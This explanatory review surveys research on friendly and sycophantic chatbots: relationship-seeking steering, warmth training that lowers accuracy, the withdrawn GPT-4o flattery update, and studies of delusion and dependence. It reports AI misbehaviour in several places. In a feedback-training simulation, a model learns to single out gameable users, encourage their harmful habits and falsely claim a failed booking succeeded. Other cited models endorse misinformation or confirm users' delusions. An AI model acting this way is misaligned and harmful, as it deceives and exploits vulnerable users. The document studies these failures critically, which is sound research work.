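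The questions were about AI assistants in general, so people seem to have generalised from one chatbot to all of them. They had no new evidence for doing so. A steering vector had made the model more likely to claim feelings, and turning λ down would have removed the claims. A developer can apparently change public opinion about AI consciousness by adjusting a chatbot's manner, whether or not AI is conscious.

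### No measurable gain in health

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Emotional health scores differed by 0.00 standard deviations between users of the relationship-seeking and cold versions (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and social health scores differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a very small average effect in either direction.

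People felt about 2.5 points more positive right after talking with a relationship-seeking version than with a cold one, but the boost from the relationship-seeking versions shrank over the month.

People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with worse emotional health than people who debated policy, but the difference was tiny (0.06 standard deviations). Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed emotions were no better or worse off, while those who debated policy were somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore see the emotional conversations as a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That interpretation relies on comparing two studies to which people were not randomly assigned.

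The trial also can't show whether a month with a chatbot is better than a month without one, because every participant had a chatbot. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, criticises earlier research on whether AI replaces human company for the same lack of a comparison group without a chatbot. The single-session study provides only a partial comparison, since people chose their own activities for the rest of the month and may have used other chatbots.

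### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience and wanting to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but some gamblers feel driven to keep playing long after they have stopped enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking using participants' daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and measured wanting using participants' weekly sadness at parting from it. They estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month.

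| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Dependency | Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Aligned disengagement | Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Satiation | Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The 23% in the dependency profile are not people with an addiction. The profile includes anyone whose liking fell and whose sadness rose, however small the changes. The statistical method also pulls each person's estimate towards the average. Since average sadness was rising, someone whose own sadness had barely changed could easily appear to want the chatbot more. Sadness is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people can be sad that something is over without any urge to go back to it.

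Kirk and colleagues qualify the comparison with addiction. Larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, whereas the largest dose of relationship-seeking put people off. Severe addiction also involves continuing despite harm, which they did not observe. They think displacement of healthier activities may be a better description. Gausen, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, went further in a December 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, describing "self reinforcement loops of attachment and separation distress". The talk's published summary refers to "addictive relationships". The trial did not follow people long enough to observe such a loop. Sadder participants were more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, but nobody checked whether they did.

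Psychologists also disagree about whether such bonds count as attachment. De Freitas argues that they do, because users of companion apps seek closeness to the chatbot, turn to it for comfort, draw confidence from it and become distressed when they lose it. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a more cautious review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that the bonds can be meaningful, but did not think the studies had established either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The trial's results are compatible with both positions, since a six-point difference in sadness could reflect a weak form of attachment or just fondness.

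### What the harm figures mean for a million users

Epidemiologists use the number needed to harm to express how many people must be exposed to a risk for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without exposure)

Kirk and colleagues calculated that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more would fit the dependency profile (a "number needed to harm" of 23). This difference of 4.3 percentage points, together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, implies that about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking version fitted the profile, compared with 21% of people with a cold one. The gap was wider between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, which is closest to real companionship, and people who discussed politics with a cold one. The number needed to harm was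 11, which implies rates of about 27% and 18%.

For a million users, the first figure implies about 43,000 extra people with the dependency profile (1,000,000 / 23), and the second implies about 91,000. These totals assume that the users resemble the trial's participants, talk to the chatbot for a few minutes each weekday for a month, and would otherwise have used a cold chatbot (to talk about politics, for the second figure). They also assume that the trial measured the effects exactly. Working back from the reported p-values gives rough 95% intervals of about zero to 87,000 for the first figure and 30,000 to 150,000 for the second. The evidence for an effect of relationship-seeking by itself is therefore borderline, and the evidence for the combination is much stronger.

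The totals count people who showed a pattern of ratings. "Harm" is too strong a word for that pattern, because the trial detected no difference in health between the relationship-seeking and cold versions. Still, if even a small fraction of those 91,000 people later developed a serious problem, thousands could be affected, and a trial of 2,000 people would be unlikely to detect this.

### Whether training selects for relationship-seeking

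Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year (95% CI 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model was at a dose of 0.28, roughly halfway between unmodified Llama and +0.5, the dose that produced the most attachment. At that rate of increase, the median model would have reached +0.5 within about a year.

Language models wrote the test prompts to bring out relationship-seeking. The scores therefore reflect how models behave when a conversation invites this behaviour, which may differ from how they behave when someone asks for help with a spreadsheet. The scores also depend on a single AI grader's judgement.

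The trial partly supports Kirk and colleagues' explanation for the trend, which is that developers train models on ratings of short exchanges. First-day ratings would have overestimated how much more engaging people would find the relationship-seeking chatbots a month later. But people still found those chatbots more engaging after twenty conversations, so training on ratings from long-term users would encourage the same trait, only less strongly. Training on ratings of helpfulness would not have encouraged it at all, so the quality developers ask raters to judge may matter as much as when they ask.

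Preference training could also increase relationship-seeking indirectly, by rewarding sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, a 2026 review, reports that answers matching a user's stated view often earn higher preference ratings. When Kirk and colleagues raised λ from −1.5 to +1.5, the model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% to 89%. If sycophancy and relationship-seeking come together, a developer who rewards one may get both. Some of what looks like a response to friendship in the trial may also have been a response to agreement.

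*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against a steady push from users toward sycophantic AI. In its experiment, 1,500 people made decisions about matters such as investments and charitable giving, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

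These findings don't contradict the trend that Kirk and colleagues found, because sycophancy in financial decisions differs from friendliness in a chat about loneliness. They do suggest that users want only moderate flattery, much as participants in the trial preferred moderate relationship-seeking. On this evidence, preference training would make a cold model friendlier but would not keep making it more intimate. A developer could test the explanation directly by training one copy of a model on first-day ratings and another on fourth-week ratings, then comparing them.

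### How far the results apply

Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with another model or another population. The closest later experiment is one of five studies, with 3,075 people in total, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Participants sought advice on personal situations every other day for three weeks from a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group used no AI. The main gap in the trial by Kirk and colleagues was the lack of such a control group. However, the later experiment varied sycophancy rather than relationship-seeking, so it addresses a related concern but does not replicate the trial.

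*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) offers a looser parallel to wanting without liking. Over more than a year, 114 people's ratings of their own dependence on AI rose on average, while their positive and negative feelings about it both weakened. Only 41% reported higher dependence at the end than at the start, so a minority drove the increase. The study had no comparison group, and people may have become more dependent because AI had become more useful at work.

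Kirk and colleagues studied the general population, and most of their participants were not looking for a companion. Participants had a button for reporting harm but pressed it only for technical problems. People in crisis, or teenagers who talk to a character for hours each night, could respond very differently. Participants were also assigned a chatbot, whereas users of companion apps choose theirs and often design its personality. A chosen companion might keep its appeal for longer.

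The trial also used an old model, Llama-3.1-70B, which came out in 2024 and is far smaller than today's leading models. Its appeal may have faded partly because its conversation was repetitive or shallow. If so, a better model that avoids this might stay enjoyable and also produce stronger attachment. Apart from the goodbye test, nearly all the results rely on self-reports, and people who have spent a month with a friendly chatbot may describe it more favorably.

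Four weeks is also too short to tell whether wanting lasts. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and 108 of the 439 who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots altogether. Many people evidently can stop, but almost two-thirds of the original users never answered the second survey, and nobody knows how many of them were still talking to their companions.

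## Training a model to be warm makes it less accurate

The month-long trial measured how people felt about friendlier chatbots but not whether the chatbots' answers were correct. Ibrahim and colleagues compared the accuracy of five language models before and after warmth training. The warm versions made more mistakes on every set of questions, and the gap was largest when the user sounded sad. Later work suggests that some of the accuracy loss in small models comes from the training process itself, and that developers can avoid much of the trade-off by aiming for warmth and accuracy together.

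### Errors by type of question

The models ranged from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o, and all dated from 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues trained them on the warm rewrites of ChatGPT replies, then asked each original model and its warm version the same questions, which had known answers. The models replied in their own words. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements.

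| Test | What it covers | Questions | Extra errors in warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and similar false claims | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 500 | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points.

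Some of the publicity confused percentage points with percentages. The *Nature* article gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reported this as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". The Telegraph reported that friendlier systems were "up to 30 per cent less accurate", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's list of press coverage.

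Suppose a model gets 12 of 100 answers wrong. A 30% increase in mistakes would raise that to about 16, while an increase of 30 percentage points would raise it to 42. The average increase of 7.4 points would raise it to about 19, which is roughly 60% more mistakes but only 8% fewer correct answers. None of the four averages in the table reaches 10 points, so the range of 10 to 30 points presumably describes the worse combinations of model, question and context.

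### Sad users and mistaken beliefs

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence to each question describing the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. When the user expressed sadness, the accuracy gap between warm and original models widened from 7.4 points to 11.9. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration or deference. The effect of sadness is a concern for companion chatbots because many people turn to them when they feel low.

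In other versions the user stated a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding that they thought it was London. Warm models' error rates on these questions were 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the message also expressed an emotion. But the gap was already about seven points when the user stated no belief, so the extra tendency to agree accounts for only around four of the 11 points.

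In one question, the user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina and said they thought he had. The original model answered that he had not, and that he and Eva Braun killed themselves in his Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945. The warm version invited the user to explore an intriguing piece of history with it. It said that many people believe Hitler escaped and that, although there was no definitive proof, several declassified American documents supported the idea. This answer never quite asserts that he escaped, but it could easily lead a reader to think he did.

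Ibrahim and colleagues report a more worrying medical example in their summary of the work. The claim that coughing can stop a heart attack is a hoax, but when asked about it, a warm model called it "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief". Someone who believed that might cough instead of calling an ambulance.

### Standard tests barely changed

The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Only the smallest model, Llama-8b, did notably worse, losing 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates on the AdvBench test.

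A developer who made a model friendlier and then reran these three tests would usually find nothing wrong. Neither would a business choosing a model by its published scores, or a company whose safety rules depend on such scores. Ibrahim and colleagues do not know which features of a task bring out the errors. Multiple-choice questions may bring out fewer because they leave little room for a vague or soothing answer, but warm models also did worse on plain trivia and no worse on mathematics. A better check would use free-text questions, including some from users who are upset or mistaken.

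The refusal result may not hold for every model either. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) applied the Oxford rewriting method to four small models and tested them with prompts designed to get past their safeguards. Warmth training made two of the four more likely to comply. They counted any reply without typical refusal language as harmful, so they may have misclassified some gently worded refusals.

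### Ruling out other causes

The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the larger models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. These models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the warm style caused the loss of accuracy, though the cold replies were also more concise than the warm ones, and GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for its cold training.

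The cold models are also evidence against another possible explanation, that GPT-4o introduced mistakes when it rewrote the replies. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals, but they explain in their preprint that they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Most factual mistakes in the warm replies would therefore have carried over, yet the cold models did not get consistently worse.

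Damage from training also can't explain why unmodified models became less accurate when instructed to be warm. When the user stated a wrong answer, those instructions lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and up to 12 for Llama-70b.

### A challenge from smaller models

The Oxford team did not train any model on the original, unrewritten ChatGPT replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the Oxford data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on each of three versions: the original replies, warm rewrites, and rewrites in a tone that suited the subject. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models, in percentage points.

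| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on the original replies reduced accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The models were trained on long, general conversations and got worse at short factual questions. Warmth in the original replies can't be the reason, because the models trained on them scored lower for empathy than before training.

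This is a serious objection to the Oxford results for small models. The drop in Llama-8b's MMLU score looks like general damage, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train cold versions of their two smallest models. The objection is weaker for the larger models, whose cold versions learned from the same conversations without a consistent loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations, which may have caused more forgetting. They tested their models on multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA. Training a large model on the original replies would test more directly who is right.

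Their own experiments with instructions also suggest that warmth can do harm. The Oxford warmth instructions cut the TriviaQA score of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 73% to 62%. GPT-4o-mini scored highest on that test when instructed to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were more erratic. The warmth instructions halved its score on medical reasoning but raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt led it to work through each problem. Warmth probably does some of the harm, but how much depends on the model and the task.

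### Why warmth might cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learned the trade-off from people. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect their relationships, so affectionate language and evasive answers often appear together in human writing. Training a model to use more affectionate language could therefore also make it more evasive, even if the training examples contained no errors. This would explain why the problem is worse when users are sad, since people are especially reluctant to contradict someone who is upset. It doesn't explain as well why warm models do worse on plain trivia questions, when the user doesn't need comforting.

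Preference training is another possible cause, if raters favour warm replies over correct ones, but the evidence is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that the signals in preference data vary and are largely appropriate. It traces the pressure towards sycophancy in training to the scoring instructions developers give automated judges. It also cites earlier work in which preferred replies were slightly more sycophantic than rejected ones in four datasets.

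*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that the steering vectors for warmth and sycophancy point in related directions. Steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the overlap between the two vectors was mathematically removed. This fits the earlier finding by Kirk and colleagues that adding a relationship-seeking vector made Llama much more sycophantic.

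Warmth may still be separable from the tendency to agree with false claims. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared the directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to agreeing with a true claim, agreeing with a false one and praising the user. In the early layers, the two kinds of agreement have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In the middle layers this falls below 0.2, and praise is nearly unrelated to either kind of agreement in all layers. A developer could in principle suppress false agreement without suppressing true agreement or praise. Praise is only one part of warmth, though, so this doesn't show that the other parts would be unaffected.

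### Combining warmth and accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang tried a similar approach, rewriting users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the replies to be warm and calming, so that the models trained on examples of kindness towards people who were hard to please. All four models became warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests than before training. When they rewrote only the users' messages, the models became safer but no warmer.

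Cheung and Yang mainly measured refusals, so their method might not prevent factual errors. General-knowledge scores fell modestly in all four models. Their example of a warm refusal is also rather weak. When asked for the best way to torture someone, the model replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant and would be happy to help if they explained further.

Shi and colleagues had some success preserving accuracy by using 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests. Even with uniformly warm replies, Llama's scores on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA did not fall. But all three warm models scored 9 to 23 points lower on an honesty test, which measures whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. Every model scored higher on honesty when the tone was matched to the subject than when it was uniformly warm. Many of the examples came from the same sources as the test questions,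 so the method would probably protect accuracy less well on unfamiliar topics.

The same tension appears in newer models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them in 500 simulated conversations. In most, the user pressed the model to agree with something unjustified, and in the rest the user shared feelings that called for acknowledgement. An automated judge separately scored sycophancy and coldness (failing to respond properly to the user's feelings and choices). The table shows how often two of the models failed under three sets of instructions.

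| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Be accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling a model to put accuracy first greatly reduced sycophancy but often made it cold. When told to be both accurate and warm, the model was more sycophantic than with the accuracy instruction alone, but much less so than with ordinary instructions, and it was still rarely cold. The colder version would have scored better on a test that measured only sycophancy. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined instructions against their own scoring rules, so the same wording would probably work less well elsewhere.

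These results concern agreement under pressure rather than factual errors, and none of the follow-up studies gave warmth training to a leading 2026 model, so the size of the Oxford effect in today's best models is unknown. The Oxford study also asked each question only once, which the later conversations showed to be a weakness. In the *FIGS* tests, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, usually when the user had a chance to push back, as people who talk to a companion every night often do.

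## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that unintentionally made ChatGPT flatter its users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations, which describe in unusual detail how a commercial chatbot gets its manner. Later studies found that flattery is common in other chatbots too, that it makes people less willing to apologise, and that many users like it.

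### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the April version on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

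By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same week. It called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Kirk and colleagues blame the same kind of feedback for the rise in relationship-seeking. On 2 May, OpenAI published a second explanation, which described how the training had worked.

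### How thumbs-up ratings reward flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up means only that the user liked the reply at the time. Someone who asks whether to quit their job and live off an untested invention may well give an enthusiastic answer a thumbs-up, long before they learn whether the invention can support them.

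The balance between signals matters as much as the signals themselves. In a simplified version with two signals, the total reward for a reply is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wU*

where *P* is the score from the main signal, *U* is the score from user ratings and *w* is the weight on user ratings. Let a frank reply score 0.6 on *P* and 0.3 on *U*, and a flattering reply 0.4 and 0.8. When *w* is 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.54 to 0.48. When *w* is 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.56 to 0.48. The main signal prefers the frank reply throughout, but above a weight of about 0.29 it no longer decides the outcome.

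These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts do not give the real ones. But the example matches OpenAI's early assessment that the April changes together weakened a primary signal that had been "holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Neither post reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

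### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a launch. One was offline evaluation, which scores a new model's answers to fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The April version generally did well on these evaluations, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the launch process.

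The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly checked for harm a malicious user might do with the model. Flattery harms people who ask for advice in good faith, so those tests were unlikely to detect it.

In an A/B test, a company gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used each version, which are much the same measures that the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. The test was therefore a poor check on this change, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn more of them whether or not its advice has got better.

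The fourth check came closest to working. Some of the staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the good test results over their impressions and launched the model. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy.

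### Protests when OpenAI replaced the model

The rollback returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which many of them were fond of. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, encouraged less emotional reliance and gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that users objected so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly (2026).

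Attachment was only part of the reason for the protests. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers preferred GPT-4o's style and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. But the episode resembles the sadness at parting that Kirk and colleagues found in their month-long trial, and some GPT-4o users had talked to their chatbot for over a year.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Business and education customers could keep using it in customised chatbots until 3 April. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates the model's appeal, because free users could not choose it, and it could still represent hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI still had to keep customers who liked the more flattering chatbot. In the same announcement, as eWeek's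 *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* reports, it promised improvements to personality and fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses".

### A simulation of targeted manipulation

Before the April update, researchers had warned about training on user ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., November 2024) simulated the process with Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. The model talked to simulated users, other language models gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings, repeating the cycle several times. The model had already had safety training and at the start behaved well in nearly all the situations.

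In one setting, Williams and colleagues had users ask a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. They made some users "gameable", meaning these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Because a model gets the highest ratings by treating the two groups differently, training that personalises a chatbot can also teach it to identify and exploit gameable users.

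The harm was hard to detect. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity hardly moved, and they did not move at all when only 2% of users were gameable. Adding safety data, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that failed, and it learned to tell users the booking had succeeded. When a second model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead.

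This shows that the behavior can emerge but doesn't predict that it will. The researchers tested only simulated users and chose which of them would reward harm. For the therapist setting, they mostly wrote profiles that made those users sound gullible or dependent, though the result held without those descriptions. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion weights, but all the models tested are small by today's standards.

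Later evidence from real products supports part of the result. The April update suggests that thumbs ratings can push a deployed model towards agreement, but it flattered users in general, so it is not evidence of targeting. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of the company's chatbot, Claude, had rated. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than they did other conversations.

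Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers generated up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult prompts and had the preference model pick the best. Picking from more replies did not much change how often the chosen reply was disempowering. The preference model was therefore safer than raw user ratings, but it did not correct the problem.

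### Flattering advice makes people less willing to apologise

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so "49% more often than humans", though this figure is easy to misread.

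On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The 11 models did so about 87% of the time on average, more than twice as often. Their rates ranged from 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate, with an average difference of 48 points. The 49% appears to be the average difference across three sets of prompts. It is also in percentage points, as a chart described by The Decoder makes clear. A 49% relative increase would bring the human rate of 39% to only 58%.

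One of the other two sets contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was to blame. Voters had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The last set described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

These percentages leave out replies that took no side, so they overstate how often a user will hear explicit approval. The human answers to general questions in Cheng and colleagues' preprint came from newspaper-style advice columnists and popular Reddit comments, and friends might have answered more kindly.

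The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how much the supportive version changed their answers on scales from 1 to 7, compared with the critical one.

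| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repair meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already had firm views about them.

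In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave each kind of reply in both a friendly, human-like tone and a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply took their side did. Making a sycophantic chatbot sound colder would therefore probably not help, and telling people that an AI had written the reply did not help either. A warm manner may still do harm indirectly, since the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models agree with mistaken users more often.

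Participants preferred the sycophantic model. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Some described it as "objective" or "honest". In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on decisions such as investments, by contrast, people enjoyed the more sycophantic chatbot less. Both findings could be right, because people may want different things in the two situations. Empty agreement is useless to someone who wants to make money from an investment, but someone who has quarrelled with their sister may want to hear that the sister was at fault.

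The experiments had no neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. So it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more willing to apologise. In the live chats, the researchers also could not know who had been at fault, and some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The study measured intentions after one conversation, but not whether the relationships suffered.

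### Delusion and dependence in real use

An unwarranted sense of being right is a mild harm compared with a delusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated what share of users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The table's last column multiplies those shares by 800 million weekly users, a figure Sharma and colleagues cite.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
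|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding the numbers together would count some users more than once. The numbers are also uncertain, because rare conditions are hard to count. If the true rate of psychosis or mania were 0.07%, a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users would flag more people wrongly than correctly.

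The first two rows also don't show that ChatGPT caused harm. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts occur in any large population, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots. The figures show how many vulnerable people the company's choices about tone could affect. Attachment is different because the users are attached to ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI's estimate does not establish that they were worse off.

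OpenAI had also asked clinicians to compare an updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. They found that the updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers about psychosis and similar conditions, 52% fewer about suicide and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. The company chose the conversations and defined what counted as undesirable, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4o, which users had campaigned to keep, was considerably worse at handling people in distress. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models.

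Sharma and colleagues looked at the chatbot's behavior as well as the user's state, using Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations. Its closeness to OpenAI's 0.07% is a coincidence, because OpenAI counted users with symptoms, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which the chatbot might mislead someone.

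Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by flattering them rather than by inventing claims. Users described plots against them or claimed to be prophets, Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users built further claims on its answers. In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on one. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most expressed no regret, and these conversations received more thumbs-ups than average, so a company cannot rely on ratings to detect a delusion while the user still believes it.

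Sharma and colleagues also found that harm was more likely when users were strongly attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. This is a correlation, and a person in crisis may be prone to both attachment and delusion. Still, the finding suggests that rapport and flattery together are worse than either alone. Among conversations that users rated, potentially disempowering exchanges became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

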